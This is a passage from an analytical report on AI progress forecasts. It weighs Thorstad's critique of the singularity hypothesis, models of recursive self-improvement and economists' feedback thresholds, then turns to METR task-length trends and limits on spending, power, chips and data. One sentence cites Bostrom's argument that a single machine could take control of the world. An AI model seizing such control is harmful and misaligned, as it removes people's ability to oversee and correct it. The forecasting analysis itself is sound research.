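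The forecaster can also say in advance what would change this forecast. A decade of growth at 1% would point to a ceiling of about 35 TW. A decade at more than 2% would mean either that people want much more energy than Europeans and Americans use today, or that the slowdown of the 2010s was temporary. In either case, the figure in the first row of the table would rise, but the physical limits below it would not change.

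## Self-improving AI: who bears the burden of proof

An AI system that is good at research could help to build a better one, whereas using more energy does little to help people find more of it. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect this feedback to make machine intelligence grow explosively. Thorstad calls their view the singularity hypothesis and argues that they have not met the burden of proof. Most of the dispute is about how much improvement a given increase in research effort produces, which economists have begun to estimate.

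### From Good's machine to Bostrom's equation

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is such an activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion requires a further assumption, because each improvement might be smaller than the last. If the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, which designs one that is 5% more intelligent, and the gains keep halving, no machine will ever be more than about 22% more intelligent than the first.

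In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out the proportionality thesis, which assumes that any increase in a machine's intelligence over its predecessor's improves its ability to design intelligent systems by the same proportion. If so, each 10% gain leads to another, and intelligence rises a thousandfold after 73 generations of machines. The thesis does not specify how long a generation lasts.

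The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought in time in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. On Thorstad's reading, intelligence in Bostrom's model takes 7.5 months to double, 17.9 months to rise a thousandfold, and 18 months to become infinite.

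We can reproduce these figures with a short equation. Let I be the machine's intelligence, starting at 1. Suppose that people supply one unit of effort, that the machine adds I units, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/I. Then

dI/dt = k·(1 + I)·I

where k is set so that people working alone would double I every 18 months. Once I is large, this is hyperbolic growth with p = 2. The table keeps k and the effort the same and changes only the recalcitrance.

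| Recalcitrance | Time to the first doubling | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first doubling takes about a year in every row, but the time to a thousandfold rise ranges from 18 months to two thousand years. Bostrom therefore needed a good reason to assume that recalcitrance falls, and he pointed to Moore's law. If computers doubled in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, recalcitrance must have fallen as 1/I.

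Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, since research on chips grew 18-fold, and that chip capacity is not intelligence. His first point is right but changes less than he suggests. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for a fixed amount of improvement, and chip density rose by a factor of hundreds of thousands while effort rose 18-fold. On Bloom and colleagues' estimates, the recalcitrance of chip density fell as I^−0.8. If effort then grew in proportion to I, growth would still be hyperbolic, with p = 1.8. Thorstad's case against Bostrom's use of Moore's law therefore depends on his second point, that intelligence may rise much more slowly than chip density.

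Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance. He argued that a computer copy of a human brain would leave many easy improvements to make, and that a machine could absorb the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large and lasting enough to support Bostrom's conclusion. Bostrom also suggested that one clever software insight might be all that is missing. That is possible, but he gave no evidence that it is likely.

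Chalmers had even less evidence for his thesis. He observed that a small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, determined whether someone could design a computer or nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about whether proportionate gains would last through many generations of machines. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer.

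### How much growth the hypothesis needs

No argument in this debate depends on intelligence growing forever. The AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum for an intelligence explosion at 100 to 1,000 times the human level, and Chalmers considered a machine as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. A thousandfold rise is ten doublings, which would take almost 350 years at 2% growth a year and twenty years at one doubling every two years. The hypothesis is therefore unusual mainly in the speed it predicts.

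Readers of *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of Thorstad's paper, disagreed about how long the acceleration must last. One thought a few days might be enough, because the break in history comes when humans stop being the most intelligent agents. Another replied that a brief acceleration would lead to something like population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly the kind of break the hypothesis describes. Both may be right about different claims. Machines might need only a few doublings to outperform people at research, but Bostrom's argument that one machine could take control of the world depends on a much larger lead.

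The phrase "a thousand times as intelligent" also has no agreed meaning. Recent work mostly avoids it by measuring how much research AI can do, or how much computing power it needs to reach a fixed level of performance.

### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence could sustain exponential or hyperbolic growth up to superhuman levels. The first is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and he thinks this is an extraordinary claim. The other four describe obstacles to such growth.

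One obstacle is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks, where the fish that remain are the hardest to catch. In the 1950s the American drug regulator approved more than forty drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, after inflation. By the 2000s it approved fewer than one. Stricter rules caused part of this decline. Since 1962, American law has required proof that new drugs work. In agriculture, rich countries raised research spending by more than 60% between 1971 and 1991, while the growth of crop yields fell by 15%. AI systems doing research might learn a field faster than people do, but the easy discoveries would already have been made.

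Bottlenecks are another obstacle. By Amdahl's law, a machine that speeds up nine tenths of a process without limit makes the whole process only ten times as fast. This limits the speed of research, but not what it eventually achieves. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) estimates that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months. At ten times that pace, its efficiency would rise a thousandfold in half a year if ideas got no harder to find. Bottlenecks are therefore a strong objection to infinite growth, but a much weaker one to ten doublings unless they combine with some other obstacle.

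Thorstad also expects physical constraints to slow any route to better AI, just as heat, the cost of factories and the size of atoms have made it harder to shrink transistors.

His last reason is that performance rises slowly with computing power. Neil Thompson and colleagues compared the two in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Thorstad adds that transistor counts rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, yet few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. This argument depends heavily on the unit used to measure performance, as Ord's example of chess ratings shows.

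### Whether "extraordinary" is a separate reason

Thorstad uses "extraordinary" to mean only that a claim has a low prior probability. The maxim does not show that the prior is low. If the prior is low because of the four obstacles, then listing the maxim alongside them counts the obstacles twice.

For example, suppose someone gives the hypothesis a probability of 10% before considering any obstacle, then decides that each of the four obstacles halves the odds. The odds fall from 1:9 to 1:144, a probability of about 0.7%. It would be a mistake to lower this number again because the claim is extraordinary.

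Even four halvings may be too many. Thorstad draws on the history of chips for three of his four obstacles (rising research effort, physical limits and the slow growth of intelligence), so they are not independent. If the four obstacles together justify only two halvings, the probability is 2.7%.

The maxim would be a separate reason if the low prior came from somewhere else, such as the record of other quantities that grew quickly. Thorstad cites world population, whose growth accelerated for a long time and then slowed. The record of computing is more favourable to rapid growth. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar rose 11,200-fold in 18 years. Bostrom's thousandfold rise in 18 months would require doublings about nine times as often. That difference is a good reason for a low prior, but not for treating the idea as close to impossible.

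Thorstad places the burden of proof on people who expect an explosion. But someone who puts the probability at 1 in 1,000 also needs evidence, because they are claiming, roughly, that some obstacle will almost certainly stop the process before the tenth doubling.

### Whether growth has accelerated like this before

A commenter on *Summary*, citing Roodman's work, replied to Thorstad that growth in the world economy has accelerated for most of history. If so, a forecast that this pattern will roughly continue is not extraordinary, and a large rise in machine intelligence would be an unsurprising part of the pattern.

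The economic record only partly supports this reply, because recent growth fits Hanson's separate jumps better than Roodman's smooth curve. By Hanson's figures, the jump to farming shortened the economy's doubling time about 280-fold and the jump to industry about 60-fold. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. There are therefore only two precedents for an acceleration as large as the one Bostrom expects.

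Karnofsky addressed the burden of proof in a 2021 post about AI that could transform the economy this century. He argued that such forecasts need less exceptional evidence than people assume, because the present is already an unusual time, with growth far above the historical norm. He also drew on a prior that Tom Davidson had calculated from how long and how hard researchers have worked on AI, much as Laplace's rule counts past trials. Davidson's prior gave human-level AI a probability of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

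One objection to this prior is that hardware progress is slowing. Some versions of Davidson's calculation count growth in computing power as further attempts at the goal, so slower improvement in chips means fewer attempts. Companies can compensate by buying more chips, but only while their budgets keep growing. The prior also concerns only human-level AI, and the claim that an intelligence explosion would follow is an additional one.

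### How much room physics leaves

Thorstad's point about physical constraints would be decisive if AI were already close to them. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimated how far AI is from those limits in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.

| Source of growth | Estimated room |
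|---|---|
| Better software | 10^13 |
| Better chips, without reversible computing | 10^6 |
| More chips, powered by sunlight reaching the Earth | 10^5 |
| More chips, powered by the Sun's whole output | a further 10^9 |

The figure for chips comes from Landauer's bound and is close to the 500,000-fold calculated earlier for the H100. The figure for software is much less certain. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations while the person grows up and learns. The estimate assumes that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10^29 operations, which implies that software could become about 10^5 times as efficient before it matched a human learner. The remaining factor of 10^8 is the midpoint of a guessed range, from 10^4 to 10^12, for how far a machine could improve on the brain's methods and on the material people learn from.

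Even the low end of this range, 10^9, is a million times more than a thousandfold rise requires. If the estimate is roughly right, the laws of physics will not stop an intelligence explosion in its early stages. But Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and accept that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches these limits. As with clock speed and air travel, something other than the hard limit may slow progress first.

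### What a doubling of research effort buys

Two effects determine whether self-improvement speeds up. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each new improvement takes more effort to find. Eth and Davidson give an example of how these effects combine when the stock of computers is fixed.

At first the computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can now run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18. The first three doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 50% more papers than the last, the first three last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

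Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, r, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If software S is proportional to E^r, where E is all past research, and AI does all new research at a rate proportional to S, then

dS/dt = c·S^(2 − 1/r)

This is the general growth law with p = 2 − 1/r. Growth is hyperbolic if r is above 1, and its percentage rate falls if r is below 1.

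Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress accelerates. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about research in general: more people working in parallel and sharing results can outweigh the rising effort each improvement takes. In chips, the clearest case, density grew by 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.7%, so r was about 5. At that r, progress would have accelerated if the number of researchers had risen in proportion to density, despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites as evidence against an explosion. For the US economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of only 0.4. Much of the dispute is about whether AI research is more like chip research or the economy as a whole.

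Eth and Davidson collected estimates that Epoch AI, an American research organisation, had made for several kinds of software. The last column shows what each value would mean if AI did all the research.

| Field | r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 19% longer |
| Linear programming (a method of planning) | 1.1 | 6% shorter |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 18% shorter |
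| Learning by trial and error, measured by data needed | 1.6 | 23% shorter |
| Solving logical constraints | 3.5 | 39% shorter |

Image recognition is the closest of these to current AI, and its range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, so even there r could be above or below 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, based partly on informal adjustments for new abilities that measures of efficiency miss.

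The estimates probably also attribute too much of the progress to researchers. Epoch AI counted the people who published in each field, but their computers became much faster over the same years, which let them run more and larger experiments. If some of the progress came from the computers, r would be lower once the stock of computers stopped growing.

Growth could still be rapid with r below 1. Eth and Davidson assume, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Ten doublings would then take about 80 days with r = 3, ten months with r = 1, and about 4.4 years with r = 0.7, where each doubling takes 35% longer than the last. Growth slows throughout in the last case, so it is not an explosion in Thorstad's sense, but a thousandfold gain in under five years would still be far faster than anything in the history of chips.

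### The strength of the feedback in 2026

Eth and Davidson's condition applies once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how close today's mixture of people and AI is to the threshold. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. It occurs if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another causes. The three describe

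- how much algorithms improve with more research effort
- how much research effort increases with more capable AI
- how much more capable AI becomes with better algorithms

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research effort at about 1, because each year algorithms have become three times as efficient while staff and computing power for research have also roughly tripled. To measure capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests and rises about 15 points with a tenfold increase in computing power. They treat capability as the exponential of this index, so the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms is about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

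Nobody has measured that response well, so the economists made a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster. Engineers at Anthropic have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold rise in productivity over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. The product of the three elasticities is therefore about 0.56.

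Feedback can still matter when the product is below 1. In this model, if human and computing inputs keep growing steadily, a product of 0.56 eventually makes algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would with no feedback. But progress would slow if those inputs stopped growing.

The choice of unit does not affect this result. If we measured capability on a scale that rose more slowly with computing power, each unit would be worth more research effort, and the product would stay the same. We therefore cannot conclude that the feedback is weak from Thorstad's observation alone that performance rises linearly while computing power rises exponentially.

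The inputs to the calculation matter much more. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one part of research. If it accounts for a third of the total, making it four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3% per point.

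Another published estimate, however, has algorithms becoming ten times as efficient each year rather than three. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and a return of 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. An estimate for small AI systems puts progress at only 1.5 times a year, which would raise the threshold to about 42%.

The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising. If one doubling, half of the reported speed-up, had come over the last four points, the recent return would be about 17%, just above their threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by its own coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparisons of research decisions, its 2025 Claude models did better than human researchers half the time,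 and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and heavier use of AI doesn't prove that research is faster. Still, the evidence fits a feedback that is getting stronger.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a closely related threshold and calls the ratio a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. Above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI, and below 1 its effects die away. In his model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the ratio, so rapid progress does not show that the process is amplifying itself. The ratio can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and fall below 1 again as research gets harder.

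Burtsev also finds that several companies can pass the threshold together when none of them passes it alone. For example, suppose improvements at each of two companies have a reproduction number of 0.7 within that company and add 0.4 at the other. The combined number is 1.1, which passes the threshold. The time it takes to build each new generation then limits the speed of growth. With a combined number of 2 and six months between generations, the extra growth can double at most every six months, or three times in Bostrom's 18 months.

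Computing power is the most serious bottleneck that the economists discuss. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90% of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but no more computers, those researchers might have to wait for their experiments to finish. Some better algorithms also help only large systems, so they could be of little use until companies had more chips. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Two economists have tried to measure how well extra researchers can replace computing power in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

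Passing the threshold might not be enough for the singularity hypothesis either. AI may become very good at improving algorithms, where a computer can quickly check whether a change works, without improving as much at tasks that are harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration. The explosion in general intelligence that Good and Chalmers had in mind would require the gains to spread to the harder-to-check tasks too.

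AI companies could supply much of the missing evidence. None of them publishes what share of its research budget it spends on running AI systems that do research, although the strength of the feedback depends directly on that share. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

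## AI computing and task length: a trend still under way

The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled every few months since 2023, while the computing power used to train the largest systems has grown about fourfold a year. Growth in clock speed and population has already slowed, so we can compare old forecasts with what happened. For AI, a forecaster in late 2026 has only a few years of noisy measurements and rough estimates of the available money, electricity and data.

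### How METR measures task length

METR gives AI systems tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to do most of the same tasks while being timed. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that METR expects the system to complete with 50% probability. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the system takes, and a system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

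To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each system's successes and failures:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The same curve gives horizons for other success rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. These figures imply a β of about 0.58, which puts the 95% horizon at just under two minutes. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar when unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. His objection is a good reason not to treat the horizon as the length of task that someone could safely delegate.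 It matters less for the growth rate, because the 80% horizon has grown at a similar pace on METR's tests.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the tasks are unrealistic and that the people timed on them were a small, biased sample. If those people all took twice as long as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. An error that grew with task length would change the doubling time, and the longest tasks have the fewest reliable human times.

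### From 3.5 minutes to at least 16 hours

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. A 20% cut is a third of a doubling, so it moves a forecast by about a month.

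The uncertainty in a single measurement is much larger. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, or 3.7 doublings. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of what it could not do. Mythos Preview came so close to the limit of what the test can measure that METR now warns that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

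METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models do worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

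### The choice of years

Going from 16 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes almost exactly seven doublings. How long those doublings take depends on which years the forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time. The table uses the rates that METR (2026) gave in January, when it introduced its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1.

| Data used | Doubling time | Years from 16 to 2,000 hours | Date reached |
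|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.75 | end of 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.5 | autumn 2028 |
| Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 2.1 | spring 2028 |
| Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 1.7 | end of 2027 |

The last two rows cover the same period and differ only in the tasks used. With the new set of tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the line between them became steeper. Poleg, who tracks METR's results file, gives slightly shorter doubling times for the longer periods, at 188 days for all years and 129 days since 2023.

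A longer record usually gives a steadier estimate, but only if the same process was at work throughout. Companies began training models to reason step by step in 2024, which is a reason to use the recent data. But a new method often brings its largest gains early, so the recent trend may not last.

Measuring tasks by human time may also distort the comparison. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2023 and 2024 fell within this easier range. But the horizon still doubled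 about every three and a half months from GPT-5 to Mythos Preview, which were both well beyond that range.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that METR's method has a different problem: it almost guarantees a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Long tasks are scarce, so solving one more can raise the estimated horizon by a large percentage. This is a good reason to distrust small departures from the line. But the method doesn't determine how many months pass before a better model arrives, so it can't explain why the line is so steep.

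### S-curves fitted to the same data

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the horizon and fitted an exponential curve to its growth. METR argues against a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and a logistic curve fitted to early data gives an unreliable estimate of the ceiling.

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Their curve passed its midpoint in June 2025, when the best model available, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value, so the implied ceiling was roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in their data, exceeded that ceiling. By the time they published in February 2026, even the low end of METR's range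 for the newest model was above it.

Sandberg and colleagues had warned that early logistic fits tend to fail in this way. The S-curve had matched the data far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But that measure counts errors in minutes, so the few longest horizons dominate it. METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, which gives a 10% error the same weight at any length. Ge and colleagues accept that the two fits are not directly comparable and say the data cannot rule out either curve. They say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, not to make their own.

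The second model from Ge and colleagues treats ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for reasoning. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, so if one stops growing, the product still grows, but more slowly. They put the midpoint for basic models in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, recent growth came from reasoning taking over as basic models slowed, and it will fade unless a third method arrives in time.

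A logistic curve's percentage growth rate has fallen to half its original value by the midpoint, so a slowdown should have been visible by this autumn, but so far it isn't. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. A midpoint a year or two later would still fit all measurements to date.

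### Why test scores level off

Many charts of AI progress show S-curves because test scores can't exceed 100%, so the flattening isn't evidence of a limit on ability. For example, when Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI had corrected the problems in between, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are far too small to explain the rise.

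The best model went from 1 success for every 19 failures to about 41 successes for every failure, a 770-fold improvement in the odds, or one doubling every six weeks. If the odds doubled again over the next six weeks, the score would rise only from 97.6% to 98.8%. Judged by the percentage, progress would seem to have almost stopped, even though the odds were improving as fast as ever. Wrong answers in the marking scheme make the score level off even sooner, because a model loses marks for solving those problems correctly.

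When AI systems score near the maximum on a test, researchers replace it with a harder one, whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks and measuring them all by how long they take humans. Although this scale has no upper limit, the tasks only go up to a certain length, so the measurements became unreliable at 16 hours.

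### Slower gains on real work

OpenAI has published success rates for the research tasks that its staff give to AI agents. They show how strongly growth depends on the reliability required. The first two rows below are OpenAI's figures, as reported by iXBT. The other two come from fitting METR's formula to those figures, assuming typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two groups.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
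|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The horizon at 50% success doubled in about five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the horizon at 80% success hardly changed. The 80% values are rough because they are far shorter than any task in the data. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed the kinds of task they delegate.

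After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, the writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, and one of 9 minutes for Google. Horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that real ability is growing much more slowly than forecasters assume and that the gap is widening. His evidence is strong for work that has to be reliable. But requiring a high success rate can also hide progress. If a fifth of all requests are too vague for anyone to complete, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time, however capable it becomes. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it removes enough of it.

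Other evidence suggests that benchmarks overstate what the models can do at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard expected of an employee, including the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A single time horizon also averages over large differences between kinds of task. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

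### How long spending can keep growing

Training a larger model takes more chips, and most of the past growth in computing power came from buying more of them. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to figures from the *Financial Times* reported by Tom's Hardware. Most of this money is for data centres, though not all of it is for AI.

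World output is about $125 trillion a year. The time-to-ceiling formula from the section on energy use shows that spending growing by 77% a year would reach a tenth of world output in five years and all of it in nine. Allowing for output growth of 5% a year in current prices adds about half a year to the first date and almost a year to the second. The growth rate of spending therefore has to fall by the early 2030s, even if AI proves as valuable as its strongest supporters expect.

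The companies' own revenue is a nearer limit. The four had total revenue of roughly $1.6 trillion in 2025. Another 77% rise would bring their investment to almost $1.3 trillion in 2027, about four fifths of their 2025 revenue. Their revenue is growing and they can borrow, but lenders will want evidence that customers will pay for what the data centres produce.

The median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the company's public prices, up from $1,500 in September. If use kept growing at that monthly rate, it would pass $600,000 a day within a year, so this growth will have to slow very soon.

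High running costs can also make people cheaper than AI for some jobs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made the training 33 times faster, and each further 1% was estimated to cost about $2,500 in human time. Each model did better than people only on budgets below a threshold, above which people got better results. The threshold ranged from $0 for the weakest model to $3,300 for the best. One project is a small sample, and the estimate of human cost is very uncertain.

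### Electricity, chips and data

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated how large a single training run could be by the end of the decade. Electric power was the tightest limit, at about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4. Chip production would allow roughly 50,000 times, data about 80,000 times, and the delay in passing signals between chips about a million times. Each estimate has a range of at least a factor of ten. Training computing grows fourfold a year, and at that rate it would take only a little over three years to go from the lowest of these limits to the highest.

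If the trend continues until about 2030, the largest training run will be 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. In 2025, Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest runs in 2030 would draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 0.95 gigawatts. The power of the largest site would have to grow by about 40% to 100% a year to reach the 2030 range, though companies can also spread one run over several sites. The United States could generate even 16 gigawatts, which is about 3% of its average electricity use, but it would be difficult to build power plants, grid connections and transformers quickly enough.

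Chip supply has a similar problem, because AI processors need stacks of fast memory that only three companies make in large quantities. When those companies moved production towards memory for AI in late 2025 and early 2026, ordinary memory became much more expensive. New factories relieve such shortages but take years to build. The limits of chip technology itself would allow about eight more doublings of energy efficiency, so they will not matter before 2030.

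The supply of text is harder to increase. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and that AI developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Developers now rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. This method needs little new human text, but it works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A shortage of human data may therefore cause slower progress on tasks that need judgment, the pattern METR found in November, while coding keeps improving.

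### Growth after spending slows

Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less computing, so ability could keep improving after budgets stop growing. For a rough estimate of how fast, suppose that computing for training now grows fourfold a year, and that once spending is flat it grows only about 1.4-fold a year as each dollar buys more. A tenfold rise in computing adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Naam reports that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon on METR's tests. The rows use the three published estimates of algorithmic progress mentioned in the previous section.

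| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Index points a year now | Points a year with flat spending | Doubling time of task length with flat spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 | 5 | 12 months |
| 3 times | 16 | 9 | 6 months |
| 10 times | 24 | 17 | 3.5 months |

The leading models have gained 14 to 16 points a year, which fits the middle row best. If that row is right, flat spending would slow the growth of task length to about the pace METR found for the whole period since 2019. That would be a large slowdown, but task length would still quadruple every year.

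The estimate could easily be too high. Research experiments also need chips, so algorithmic progress would probably slow along with spending. However, using AI in research could speed progress up. On 5 November METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data, described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). It was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause, and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

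METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about these obstacles several times and was not confident. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgment. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. OpenAI's index, at 16.4 points a year, shows much less acceleration.

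### Forecasts of slowing and of continuation

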